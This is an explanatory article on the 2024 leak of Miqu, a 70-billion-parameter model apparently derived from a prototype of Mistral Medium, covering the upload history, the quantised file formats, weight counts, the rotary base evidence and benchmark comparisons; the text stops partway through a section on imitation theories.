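# The 2024 Miqu leak of a prototype Mistral Medium model

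## What happened in January 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous account, miqudev, uploaded a large language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users shortened the name to Miqu. Many who tried it thought its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, the French company Mistral AI's strongest model, which customers could use only through an online service. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on the social network X that an employee of an early-access customer (a company that receives a model before general release) had leaked an old Mistral model. He did not name Mistral Medium, and the main unanswered question about the leak is how the two models are related.

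### Weights, access and training

A large language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from the text so far and a long list of numbers set during training. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and the "70b" in Miqu's name means it has roughly 70 billion of them. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who has the files and a powerful enough computer can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

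Some companies release open, or open-weight, models, whose weights anyone can download, usually under a licence that sets out the permitted uses. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions over the internet and receive answers. The company can then charge for each use and cut off customers it no longer wants to serve. If the weights leak, it can do neither to people running the leaked copies.

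Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much cheaper. It uses a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to shape how the model behaves. In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model further on a body of general text comparable in size to the original. The new model starts from the old one's weights but can end up with quite different abilities. In 2023, outsiders usually started from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta with up to 70 billion parameters.

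### What Mistral gave away and what it sold

Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. The company became known for models that anyone could download for free. It released Mistral 7B, a small model with 7.3 billion parameters, in September 2023, and Mixtral 8x7B in December. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains several parallel sub-networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text, so it runs faster than an ordinary model with the same 46.7 billion parameters. Mistral released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

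Mistral opened its API in the same month that it released Mixtral, at first with a waiting list, and offered three models. The software developer Simon Willison explained at the time in *Mixtral of experts* that "Mistral-tiny" was the company's 7B model and "Mistral-small" was Mixtral, so customers could have downloaded both for free. "Mistral-medium" was closed, and Mistral did not publish its size. Second State (2024), a company that makes software for running models, summarised Mistral's announcement as offering a better-performing prototype that was still being tested.

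Outsiders could judge Mistral Medium only by its answers, and they rated it highly. Mistral claimed that Medium could compete with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 10 January 2024 LMSYS, which ranks models by asking people to vote between their answers, announced on X that Mistral Medium had collected more than 6,000 votes and reached the level of Anthropic's Claude (post reproduced by Second State). Mistral had raised €385 million in December, at a valuation above €2 billion, and Mistral Medium was the only product in its API that wasn't available for free elsewhere. In *Discussion Thread*, cekal, an early user of the leaked files, called the model the company's "main cash cow" and worried about the damage a leak could do.

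Mistral's earlier releases had some influence on how people interpreted the events of January. The company had released Mistral 7B through a torrent, a link for downloading a file from other users' computers instead of from a company website. On 8 December 2023 it did the same with Mixtral, posting a link to an 87 GB file with no explanation. A full description followed three days later. Willison called this "a neat marketing trick" that the company had used before. People who followed Mistral were used to it releasing powerful models this way, so when Miqu appeared with Mistral's prompt format and almost no description, the idea that Mistral had "leaked" it on purpose did not seem far-fetched. Unlike Miqu, however, the earlier releases had been posted from Mistral's own account.

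### The upload and the first copies

The user miqudev uploaded the first model file to the *miqu-1-70b* repository on Hugging Face on 26 January 2024, according to the repository's commit history, a public log of every change. This history, which begins the same day, is the firmest evidence for when the leak started. VentureBeat, whose story most other outlets followed, dated the upload "on or about January 28". Second State's article supports the earlier date. It describes the upload as six days old and Mensch's statement as having come "this morning", which puts the upload on 25 or 26 January.

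The first file was 25.5 GB, the smallest of the three that were eventually uploaded. All three contained Miqu in quantised form, with each weight stored in fewer bits than usual. Before the other two appeared, miqudev added a model card, a page describing the model, which was only 491 bytes long even after an update. miqudev called Miqu the "First model in the potential series", gave the Mistral prompt format (the pattern of markers that separates a user's questions from the model's answers) and listed a few technical settings. The card included no information about who had trained the model, the training data or the licence.

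miqudev then added a file of 41.4 GB, and after it miqudev uploaded the largest, of 48.8 GB, which stored the weights in about five bits each. The exact days of these two uploads are less certain. The largest file was certainly there by 30 January, because another user built a copy from it on that day. It may have been there by the 28th. On that date alpindale, in *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, started a page for a converted version, and the page belongs to a branch with the name "q5", the usual shorthand for five-bit files. That is suggestive and no more, since a branch can be younger than the commits it contains.

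The link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, is known only from press reports. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user, "possibly" miqudev, posted it there on the day of the upload. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the same sequence. Neither outlet reproduced the post or offered evidence about who wrote it. If the link did go up on 28 January, it came two days after the first file, and the reporters probably mistook the day people noticed the model for the day it was uploaded. Alternatively, the link may also have gone up earlier, which would make the press dates for both the upload and the link late. In a comment under Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*, a reprint of the VentureBeat story, a reader wrote that participants in a standing 4chan thread on language models hear of such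 things days before the press does. This would fit either version.

Copies in other formats followed quickly. Miqudev's files were in GGUF, a format that is awkward for further training. It is used by llama.cpp, a program that lets people run large models on modest hardware. Alpindale's conversion was for PyTorch, the standard toolkit for training models. On 30 January, a user named 152334H uploaded *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a 16-bit version that became widely used. According to the model card, 152334H had "dequantised" the five-bit file, and described the result as less wrongly arranged than alpindale's. The conversion did not restore the precision that compression had removed. One Hugging Face user compared the result to a scan of a blurry photograph, no sharper than before but much easier to edit.

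By then people were also preparing for the files to disappear. On the page for the 16-bit copy, cekal reported having made a backup and urged 152334H to make one too. The same message described the link to Mistral as unconfirmed "as of Jan 30", the day before the company's statement.

### First tests

Users began testing Miqu before they knew what it was. On Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* page, the user Nexesenex listed benchmark scores for the smallest file, dated 29 January, in a table that already gives the model type as "Mistral_Medium". Both the date and the label should be treated with caution. The same two clock times recur for tests on different days, which suggests that Nexesenex entered them by hand, and the page includes results from as late as March. At most, the table shows that somebody was testing the model within about three days of the first upload.

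On 30 January, the X user Teortaxes claimed to be completely certain that Miqu was the model available as Mistral Medium on Perplexity Labs, a site where visitors could try various models. *Mistral Medium leak confirmed* (Demirkol, 2024) reproduced the post. Teortaxes thought an imitation could plausibly know the standard puzzles, but was convinced because the two models also phrased their answers identically in Russian, which seemed far too much trouble for a prankster. The next day, another user, anton, posted that Miqu ranked just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and asked whether this was a "legit model leak". VentureBeat also mentions a score on the EQ-Bench test that approached GPT-4's.

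Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wrote on LinkedIn that Miqu had quickly become one of the best open models, if not the best, and wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Labonne thanked 152334H for the 16-bit copy and expected fine-tuned versions to overtake GPT-4 soon. VentureBeat reported these remarks.

### The explanations in circulation

Before Mensch's statement, users and reporters had at least five explanations for the model. Three of them assumed that Mistral had made it but differed over who had released it. The first was that Mistral had planned the release. VentureBeat and The Decoder both reported this guess and connected it with the company's unusual way of releasing models. VentureBeat also reported speculation that an insider had acted alone, either a Mistral employee or someone at a customer that had received the weights. An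 employee would normally have had access to the model, but a customer would have had the weights only if Mistral had shared them with other companies, which was not public at the time.

The remaining two explanations denied that the weights were Mistral's. Both came up in a discussion that the user mrfakename opened on Miqu's page by asking how miqudev had trained the model and on what data. Mrfakename then asked whether it was a "frankenmerge", a theory that came from another user, nisten. The term is hobbyists' slang for a model assembled from parts of existing ones, often by stacking layers from two or more of them. Merges were popular because they cost almost nothing compared with training, and some performed surprisingly well. One participant asked which models anyone could have merged to get this result, since Miqu used Mistral's prompt format and few other models did. Another pointed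 out that nisten had earlier made a different claim, that Miqu was a mixture of experts.

The other outsider theory was that Miqu imitated Mistral Medium. A commenter in the same discussion thought somebody had built a mixture of experts and fine-tuned it on Mistral Medium's answers, which would explain the close match in style. Anyone with API access can collect such answers and train another model on them without seeing the original's weights. A second user objected that the file contained no router, the component that assigns text to the different experts in a model like Mixtral. Even if that was right, someone could still have trained another kind of model on Mistral Medium's answers.

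One participant agreed that Miqu resembled Mistral Medium and guessed that it was an early version on the Llama architecture, which Mistral had possibly made in a hurry to show to investors. The investor theory was about why the model existed, and it was compatible with any of the three accounts of how the model got out.

The five explanations require different kinds of evidence. Anyone with a copy of the files could look for signs of a merge or an imitation, because those explanations concern how the weights were made. It was harder for outsiders to tell whether the leak came from Mistral, one of its employees or a customer, because the same file could have come from any of them. Only someone who knew which people had received the weights could tell.

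### Mistral's statement

In a post on X on 31 January, Mensch blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said the model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. VentureBeat published its story the same day, and Slashdot readers were commenting on the reprint by seven that evening.

Mensch also proposed an edit to the model card on Hugging Face, under the title "Might consider attribution". VentureBeat incorrectly described it as a comment. According to the log, miqudev accepted the edit, and the card grew from 491 bytes to about 8.5 kilobytes. In the discussion below the proposed edit, one user called it the funniest request of its kind ever made, and another grouped the episode with the company's first torrent release.

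Coverage over the next two days was imprecise about technical details. A sentence in VentureBeat's story could be read as saying that Mixtral was a retrained Llama 2, though Mensch had said this only of the leaked model. The Decoder described the leaked model as an older Mistral model, which is as far as Mensch's statement went. Demirkol's story on 2 February had a headline declaring the Mistral Medium leak confirmed.

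## What the uploaded files showed

Anyone who downloaded Miqu could read the size and arrangement of its parts without running it, because a model file must list them for a program to load it. Miqu had the same structure as Meta's Llama 2 70B, except for one unusual setting. This ruled out some early guesses about how the model was made, but it did not show who made it.

### The model card

In the original card, *miqu 70b*, miqudev labelled the prompt format "Mistral". The format puts a pair of instruction tags around each question and an end marker after each answer. Users took it as a sign of Mistral's involvement, but it was weak evidence because anyone who fine-tunes a model can teach it any format. Meta's Llama 2 chat models also use instruction tags, according to the Meta model card reproduced by TheBloke, a Hugging Face user who published quantised copies of popular models. Meta's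 format has extra tags for general instructions to the model, which miqudev's example lacked.

The card also mentioned "32k seen tokens". A token is a word or part of a word, and miqudev presumably meant that the model had been trained on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens. Llama 2's limit was about 4,000. A warning next to this read, in capitals, "DO NOT CHANGE ROPE SETTINGS". RoPE, or rotary position encoding, is how these models keep track of the order of tokens. Hobbyists often adjusted it by hand to make Llama 2 models accept longer texts, and miqudev was telling them that Miqu didn't need this.

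Finally, miqudev had tested the model only at a temperature of 1 and a "top-p" of 0.95, two settings that control how random the choice of each token is. Anyone with a copy of the model could have done this.

### Quantisation and the three files

*gguf.md*, from the ggml software library that llama.cpp runs on, specifies the GGUF format. A GGUF file begins with named settings, such as the number of layers in the model. Next comes a list of tensors, which are tables of numbers, with the name, dimensions and number format of each. The weights come last. The settings can include an author, a licence and a parent model, but these entries are optional, and whoever makes the file can write anything there. The dimensions are much harder to fake, because a program that reads the wrong ones will usually fail to load the model.

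llama.cpp quantises weights in small blocks. In the formats that miqudev used, it replaces each weight with a small whole number, q, and stores two further numbers, a and b, for the whole block. To run the model, the program calculates each weight as a × q + b, a formula that appears in *k quants*, the part of llama.cpp's source code that defines these formats. Suppose a block contains six weights, and q has two bits, so that it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. With a = 0.20 and b = −0.30, the result is as follows. The last row shows the same block with five bits, which allow 32 different values of q and therefore much smaller steps.

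| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (two bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight after two-bit rounding | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weight after five-bit rounding | −0.300 | −0.165 | −0.029 | 0.048 | 0.106 | 0.300 |

Two-bit quantisation rounds both −0.17 and −0.02 to −0.10, so nobody can tell which was which from the quantised file alone. Five-bit quantisation keeps them distinct and changes no weight by more than 0.01.

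Real blocks are larger. In the five-bit format, a block has 32 weights, and eight blocks form a "super-block" of 256. The weights take 256 × 5 = 1,280 bits. Each block's a and b take six bits each, which adds 96 bits across the eight blocks, and two 16-bit numbers that set the scale for the whole super-block add 32. The total is 1,408 bits, or 5.5 per weight.

Miqu has about 69 billion weights, so miqudev's 25.5 GB file averages about 3.0 bits per weight, the 41.4 GB file 4.8 and the 48.8 GB file 5.7. These averages are a little higher than the formats' nominal figures because llama.cpp stores some of the more sensitive tensors with extra precision. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 138 GB.

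miqudev never uploaded a 16-bit version. It's possible that miqudev didn't have one, but Nexesenex, whose tests are on Hugging Face, thought that miqudev had probably made the smallest file from 16-bit weights. There may also be a mundane explanation. TheBloke's page notes that Hugging Face did not accept files larger than 50 GB, so anyone uploading a larger version had to split it. Miqu's largest file was just under the limit.

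### Counting the weights

The clearest list of Miqu's dimensions is in alpindale's *miqu-1-70b-pytorch / config.json*, the settings file for the first PyTorch version. It gives 80 layers, a width of 8,192, an inner width of 28,672, 64 attention heads with 8 key-value heads, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. One constant appears as 0.000009999999747 (with further digits) instead of 0.00001, a small clue that alpindale took these settings from the leaked file and not from Llama 2's published configuration. GGUF stores this setting as a 32-bit number, which turns 0.00001 into the longer value.

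A configuration with 105 layers is also in circulation, but it belongs to an enlarged model that somebody later built from 152334H's copy.

Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The width is how many numbers represent a token as it passes from layer to layer. The 64 attention heads divide these numbers between them, so each head works with 128. For each head, the model calculates a "query" and compares it with the "keys" of earlier tokens to determine how much of their "values" to use. Each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values, so there are eight sets, and the key and value tables are only 8 × 128 = 1,024 wide.

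| Part of the model | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output tables | 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 134,217,728 |
| Key and value tables | 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Feed-forward tables | 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 704,643,072 |
| Scaling values | 2 × 8,192 | 16,384 |
| **One layer** | sum of the above | 855,654,400 |
| 80 layers | 80 × 855,654,400 | 68,452,352,000 |
| Vocabulary tables (input and output) | 2 × 32,000 × 8,192 | 524,288,000 |
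| Final scaling values | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| **Whole model** | | 68,976,648,192 |

Llama 2 70B has the same dimensions and therefore the same total. The file sizes provide a check that doesn't depend on alpindale's list. Each extra layer would add about 0.6 GB to the five-bit file, so a model with 105 layers would need about 64 GB instead of 48.8 GB. The next table compares Miqu's files with those of two Meta models quantised by the same methods, Llama 2 70B and CodeLlama 70B (a version of Llama 2 for writing code). The figures for the Meta models come from TheBloke's *Llama-2-70B-GGUF* and *CodeLlama 70b hf GGUF*.

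| Format | Miqu | Llama 2 70B | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit (Q2_K) | 25.5 GB | 29.3 GB | 25.5 GB |
| Four-bit (Q4_K_M) | 41.4 GB | 41.4 GB | 41.4 GB |
| Five-bit (Q5_K_M) | 48.8 GB | 48.8 GB | 48.8 GB |

The exception is the two-bit version of Llama 2. TheBloke made it in 2023, several months before Meta released CodeLlama 70B, and llama.cpp's developers probably changed which tensors got extra bits in between. If so, somebody made Miqu's smallest file with a version of llama.cpp from the months before the leak. Matching sizes don't show that two models are the same, since CodeLlama's match Miqu's in every row but its weights are different.

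### The rotary base

Miqu differs from Llama 2 in a setting called the rotary base. Without some way of marking positions, the attention calculation would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of tokens. Rotary encoding solves this by rotating the queries and keys. It splits the 128 numbers in each head into 64 pairs, treats every pair as a point on a flat surface, and turns the point by an angle that depends on the token's position. For pair i, counting from 0 to 63, the angle in radians is

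position × base^(−2i/128).

When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

The first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. Each later pair turns more slowly. With Llama 2's base of 10,000, the last pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full circle, so it turns by only 27 degrees over the 4,096 tokens of Llama 2's training texts. Over 32,768 tokens, it turns by 217 degrees, far beyond any angle it reached in training, and the model's answers become incoherent.

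A higher base slows the rotation. At 1,000,000, the last pair turns by about 2 degrees over 32,768 tokens, well within the range a Llama 2 model was trained on. But neighbouring tokens then differ by smaller angles, so a developer has to train the model further until it can work with the finer differences.

Alpindale's file gives Miqu's base as 1,000,000 and its maximum length as 32,764 tokens, four short of the usual 32,768. A settings file can be wrong, but Nexesenex checked the base by running the two-bit version with several values. The test measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Nexesenex used 512-token passages from Wikipedia and ran the same test on CodeLlama 70B.

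| Rotary base | Miqu's perplexity | CodeLlama 70B's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |

Miqu did best at the base value in its file and steadily worse as Nexesenex moved away from it. This is good evidence that its developers trained it with a base of about a million, and it supports miqudev's warning. CodeLlama 70B did best at 10,000, although Nexesenex understood its official base to be 1,000,000. The comparison also makes it very unlikely that Miqu was a disguised CodeLlama 70B, which came out a few days after Miqu.

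Other results on the page support the claim of a longer context. Miqu's perplexity fell from 3.86 on passages of 4,096 tokens to 3.69 on passages of 6,144, while CodeLlama's jumped from 5.6 to 154. Nexesenex later tested a heavily compressed Miqu at 8,192 tokens, only a quarter of the length on the card, and found no such jump.

### A mixture of experts or a merge

One early guess was that Miqu was a mixture of experts. Each mixture layer in such a model needs a router with its own weights. The GGUF specification names this tensor "ffn_gate_inp" and has separate settings for the number of experts. The name is easy to confuse with "ffn_gate", a tensor in ordinary Llama models that is unrelated to routing. Amateur mixtures also need routers, and users of *mergekit-moe*, a program that combines several Llama or Mistral models into a mixture, have to choose how to set them up.

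Only one user in mrfakename's discussion objected that Miqu had no router, and that user didn't post a list of tensors. Other evidence supports the same conclusion more strongly. Alpindale's settings are for an ordinary Llama model and include none for experts, and the ordinary design already accounts for the full size of the files. 152334H also converted the weights with a program written for Llama 2 70B's exact dimensions. Since the converted model wrote fluent English, the tensors must have had those dimensions. Together these facts rule out a mixture of experts about as firmly as possible without a published tensor list.

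The merge theory is harder to test, because "merge" covers more than one technique. A frankenmerge made by stacking layers usually has more layers than the models that went into it. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes one later made from Miqu itself, by stacking layers 0 to 40, then layers 20 to 60, and so on, for a total of 120. Miqu's 80 layers are evidence against a merge of this type, though someone could in principle stack exactly 80 layers from different 70B models.

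Other merges average the weights of two models and leave the shape unchanged, so the number of layers can't rule out a blend. *midnight miqu 70b v10*, a summary by the software company PromptLayer, describes Midnight Miqu as a blend of Miqu and another model that still has 70 billion parameters. The rotary base is more helpful, because a blend of ordinary Llama 2 models would presumably work best at their base of 10,000, and Miqu didn't. Nexesenex knew of no Llama 2 models with a base of 1,000,000 apart from the CodeLlama family. To make Miqu by merging, someone would have needed unpublished models or a good deal of further training afterward. That makes a simple hobbyist merge implausible, but only a comparison of the weights could settle the matter.

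### Why the same shape is not proof of descent

Several users concluded that Miqu came from Llama 2. In *Arch speculations*, grimulkan first guessed that somebody had raised the rotary base of Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it, which grimulkan believed nobody had yet tried with a model of that size. Another participant agreed, because Miqu matched Llama 2 70B in size and speed and converted in the same way, but thought that somebody had added something of Mistral's to it. Grimulkan then looked at the architecture and found a Llama 2 variant with what seemed to be Llama's tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens. Grimulkan admitted not having looked closely or compared any weights.

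The tokenizer is a better clue than the shape. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 both have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, but their token lists differ. An early version of 152334H's model card, reproduced in *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*, shows the converted Miqu producing coherent prose with a tokenizer from a Llama 2 7B model. If Miqu had numbered its tokens differently, its input and output would have been nonsense, so it used Llama's numbering, at least for the tokens in that example.

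A model learns a separate row of weights for each token, so a developer who starts from Llama 2's weights will normally keep its tokenizer. Changing the token numbering would match tokens to the wrong rows. Mistral had its own tokenizer and less reason to use Meta's for a model trained from scratch.

A developer would still have some reason to use Llama 2's design and tokenizer for a completely new model, because existing programs for running Llama models would work without changes. Meta had published both, so a developer could copy them, fill the weight tables with random numbers and train the model from scratch. The result would have the same dimensions and file sizes as Miqu, but its weights would have no statistical resemblance to Llama 2's.

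The shape also doesn't distinguish Miqu from CodeLlama, a known descendant of Llama 2. At most, the shape, the tokenizer and the raised base together make a Llama 2 origin the most likely explanation. They don't show whether Mistral or someone else did the later training.

### The 16-bit copies

Comparing weights was easier in PyTorch than in GGUF. According to a participant in grimulkan's discussion, alpindale made a 16-bit copy from the five-bit file with help from a user called Ycros. However, the model file in one branch of alpindale's PyTorch repository is 48.8 GB, the same size as the leaked five-bit file, while a full 16-bit version should be 138 GB. That branch may have held the compressed weights in a different file format.

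Something was also wrong with alpindale's conversion. alpindale, in *Conversion to pytorch*, thanked 152334H for "the fix" and asked for the script. 152334H replied with a recipe of three steps:

1. Use llama.cpp's quantisation program to write the five-bit weights out as 16-bit numbers.
2. Apply a small patch to llama.cpp's conversion program and run it to extract information about the tensors.
3. Run a separate script to put the weights into the form that PyTorch expects.

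152334H warned that the last script was "hardcoded for llama2-70b shape". The details of the original error aren't clear from the exchange, but one likely place is the query and key tables. llama.cpp and PyTorch arrange the rows of these tables in different orders because they pair the numbers differently for rotary encoding. If a converter gets the order wrong, the tables still have the right dimensions and the model still loads, but it rotates the wrong pairs of numbers and computes attention incorrectly.

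Even a perfect conversion could not recover what quantisation had removed. In the two-bit example above, a 16-bit file could store −0.10 with more digits, but it could not restore the original values, −0.17 and −0.02. The 138 GB copy therefore contained no more information about the original model than the 48.8 GB file.

How much quality Miqu lost to quantization is unknown, because nobody outside Mistral has published a comparison with the original weights. Tests of Llama 2 70B in llama.cpp's *perplexity* documentation give an idea. An older four-bit format raised perplexity by 3.61%, and a slightly larger one raised it by 2.37%. The five-bit format should lose less, and TheBloke described its loss of quality as "very low". The two-bit file lost much more. Nexesenex made a new two-bit version from miqudev's five-bit file, using sample text to decide which weights most needed accurate rounding,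 and this lowered perplexity from 4.31 to 4.22.

152334H also compared the 16-bit copy with the five-bit original on a request for extravagant prose about a "catgirl". The original ran in llama.cpp at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, and the copy ran in PyTorch, also without random choices. The two answers were identical for the first 22 words, up to "there exists a creature". The copy then continued with "of such enchanting allure" and the original with "so enchantingly adorable", and after that they shared only some phrases.

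152334H did not explain the difference. The most probable cause is rounding, since the two programs do different arithmetic even when they start from practically the same weights. *Llama 2 70B*, a page for an older format of llama.cpp files, describes an eight-bit format that llama.cpp uses for intermediate results, while PyTorch kept 16 bits. The rounding errors are tiny, but they pass through 80 layers and can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely, such as at 30.1% and 30.0%. Once one program has written "of" and the other "so", each bases its next choice on a different text, and the answers drift apart.

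A split like this is therefore not evidence that 152334H had damaged the weights. If anything, the 22 identical words suggest that the conversion had worked. The same model can give different answers at temperature 0 when run on different software, which complicates any comparison between a leaked copy and a model behind a company's API.

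## Comparing Miqu's answers and scores with Mistral Medium's

Users did not have Mistral Medium's weights, so they could compare it with Miqu only by the two models' answers. Many did so in late January 2024 and found that Miqu sounded like Mistral Medium and had similar test scores. The records they left are too limited to show whether the two were the same model.

A careful comparison would send both models the same prompts, with the same format and randomness settings. The tester would need many answers to each prompt, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice at ordinary settings, and different software can change the answer even without randomness, as in 152334H's test. The tester would also need a control, such as Mixtral, to tell whether Miqu resembled Mistral Medium in particular or Mistral's models in general. An API customer can't see whether the provider has added its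 own instructions to the prompt or changed a setting.

### The side-by-side comparisons

The best-known comparison is Teortaxes' post of 30 January about identical phrasing in Russian. The text Demirkol reproduced doesn't include the prompts, temperature or number of attempts. Teortaxes also used Perplexity Labs, another company's site, which may have had its own settings.

The choice of Russian makes the observation more interesting. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023), which announced the API, listed English, French, Italian, German and Spanish as the languages Mistral Medium had mastered, so someone who wanted to imitate the model would have had little reason to collect its answers in Russian. But two models that Mistral had trained on similar data could easily share turns of phrase in any language.

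The only evidence on French is an impression of Miqu, with no comparison to the API. Nexesenex, a French speaker, thought Miqu's French was good enough for a proper chat, without the feeling of talking to a "broken bot".

Another user, cekal, ran the 16-bit copy compressed to four bits, with a temperature of 1 and a penalty on repeated words, and found it better than Mixtral. Such a penalty changes a model's wording, so these settings would have been poor for comparing style. cekal asked others to share prompts and screenshots but posted no answers from Mistral Medium.

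Second State asked the two-bit Miqu file a trick question about how many apples someone has left if they have five today and ate three last week. Miqu answered correctly and Mistral 7B did not. Second State called Miqu "aka mistral medium" when describing the result, but it had not asked Mistral Medium the question, and Mixtral had also answered correctly. Impressions of style also differed, and Miqu reminded one participant in mrfakename's discussion of Anthropic's Claude.

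These comparisons are all anecdotal. None of the testers reported how many times they tried each prompt or how similar two answers from the same model would be.

### The benchmark scores

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, so their results are easier to compare than impressions. Miqu's early scores came from four sources. An X user called N8 Programs posted one, which TechBriefly reproduced, and anton posted two more the next day. 152334H and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models on Hugging Face, each ran several tests on the 16-bit copy.

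| Benchmark | Task | Miqu's score | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Judge how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions | 83.5 | N8 Programs, four-bit file |
| MT-Bench | Hold short conversations, which GPT-4 grades | Just below Mistral Medium | anton, no settings given |
| HumanEval | Write short Python programs that pass a set of tests | About 61% | anton, no settings given |
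| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 74.0% | 152334H, zero-shot |
| MMLU | Same | 75.5% | Leaderboard, five-shot |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems in words | 70.4% | 152334H, five-shot |
| GSM8K | Same | 67.7% | Leaderboard, five-shot |

The leaderboard's MMLU result may have been slightly higher than 152334H's because its test was five-shot, meaning the prompt began with five solved examples, while 152334H's was zero-shot, with no examples. This cannot explain the gap on GSM8K, where both used five examples. That gap was 2.7 percentage points, about twice the standard error of 1.3 points that 152334H gave for the variation expected from the choice of questions. But both runs used the same benchmark, so differences in software or in how each program extracted the final answer are a more likely cause.

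152334H was puzzled by a much larger standard error of 12 points for MMLU as a whole. With about 14,000 questions, it should have been around 0.4 points. The large figure probably reflects differences between subjects, since Miqu's scores ranged from 41% in abstract algebra to 94% in school-level government and politics.

In the two direct comparisons with Mistral Medium, Miqu scored slightly higher on EQ-Bench, according to N8 Programs, and slightly lower on MT-Bench, according to anton. Neither difference means much. In *Is the difference really significant?*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user quoted the original EQ-Bench paper, which found that repeated runs of the same model varied by 2.93% on average, or about 2.4 points at Miqu's score. The same discussion gives Miqu's score as 82.91, more than half a point below N8 Programs' result.

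MT-Bench has a similar problem, because different models can get similar scores. Mistral AI reported 8.6 out of 10 for Mistral Medium and 8.3 for Mixtral. The company also published a table of other benchmark scores, but these were for the "base" versions of its models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Miqu had received that training, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

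Miqu and Mistral Medium had nearly the same scores, as expected if they were the same model. But many pairs of unrelated models also score within a few points of each other. Comparing the answers question by question would have been more informative, because two copies of one model should mostly fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong options, while two unrelated models with equal totals will often fail on different questions.

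### Whether Miqu was close to GPT-4

VentureBeat's headline described the model as "nearing GPT-4 performance". The article's evidence was EQ-Bench, on which N8 Programs had found Miqu better than every model except GPT-4. That ranking doesn't show how far Miqu was behind GPT-4, and EQ-Bench tests a narrow skill. N8 Programs argued that EQ-Bench results closely track broader measures, citing a 0.97 correlation with MMLU. A correlation across many models can be that high even if some models' scores are far from the overall trend.

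Miqu seems to have been one of them. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra scored 85 to 90% on MMLU, depending on how the testers phrased the prompts. Miqu's best result was 75.5%, so it got 1.6 to 2.5 times as many questions wrong as they did.

TechBriefly also described a test with 18 multiple-choice questions from German exams on data protection. Miqu answered 17 correctly, while GPT-4 and Mixtral got all 18 right. Miqu also did not follow an instruction to acknowledge information with just "OK". A difference of one question is too small to rank the models, but the result doesn't support the idea that Miqu performed at GPT-4's level.

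Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's six benchmarks with harder ones later in 2024. Miqu's average fell from 76.59 to 28.82:

| Later benchmark | Task | Miqu's score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions about an answer's form | 51.82 |
| BBH | Solve varied reasoning problems | 43.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder questions with up to ten options | 35.87 |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from long stories | 17.21 |
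| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 13.42 |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest of a set of competition problems | 10.80 |

The fall in Miqu's scores looks larger than it was because the new leaderboard also changed the scale, setting the score for random guessing on multiple-choice tests to zero. GPQA has four options per question, so Miqu's 13.42 corresponds to about 35% correct. Its MMLU-Pro score corresponds to about 42%. These results show that Miqu was weak at difficult science and mathematics. They don't show how far it was from GPT-4, which was not on the leaderboard because its weights were closed.

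"Near GPT-4" was therefore a fair description of Miqu's EQ-Bench ranking at the end of January 2024, but too generous for the model as a whole. In March or later, the user david-infinimol reported that a model derived from Miqu had taken eighth place on EQ-Bench, ahead of both Miqu and Mistral Medium. EQ-Bench has since moved to a new version based on role-play and lists the older test as "legacy", so the score of 83.5 can't be compared with current results.

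### Imitations and related models

Even a thorough comparison of style would have left two other explanations open. The first is imitation, the theory from mrfakename's discussion that somebody had fine-tuned another model on Mistral Medium's answers. Such a model can pick up the original's typical openings, answer structure and refusal phrases. It can also learn the answers to well-known puzzles if the imitator's prompts included them.

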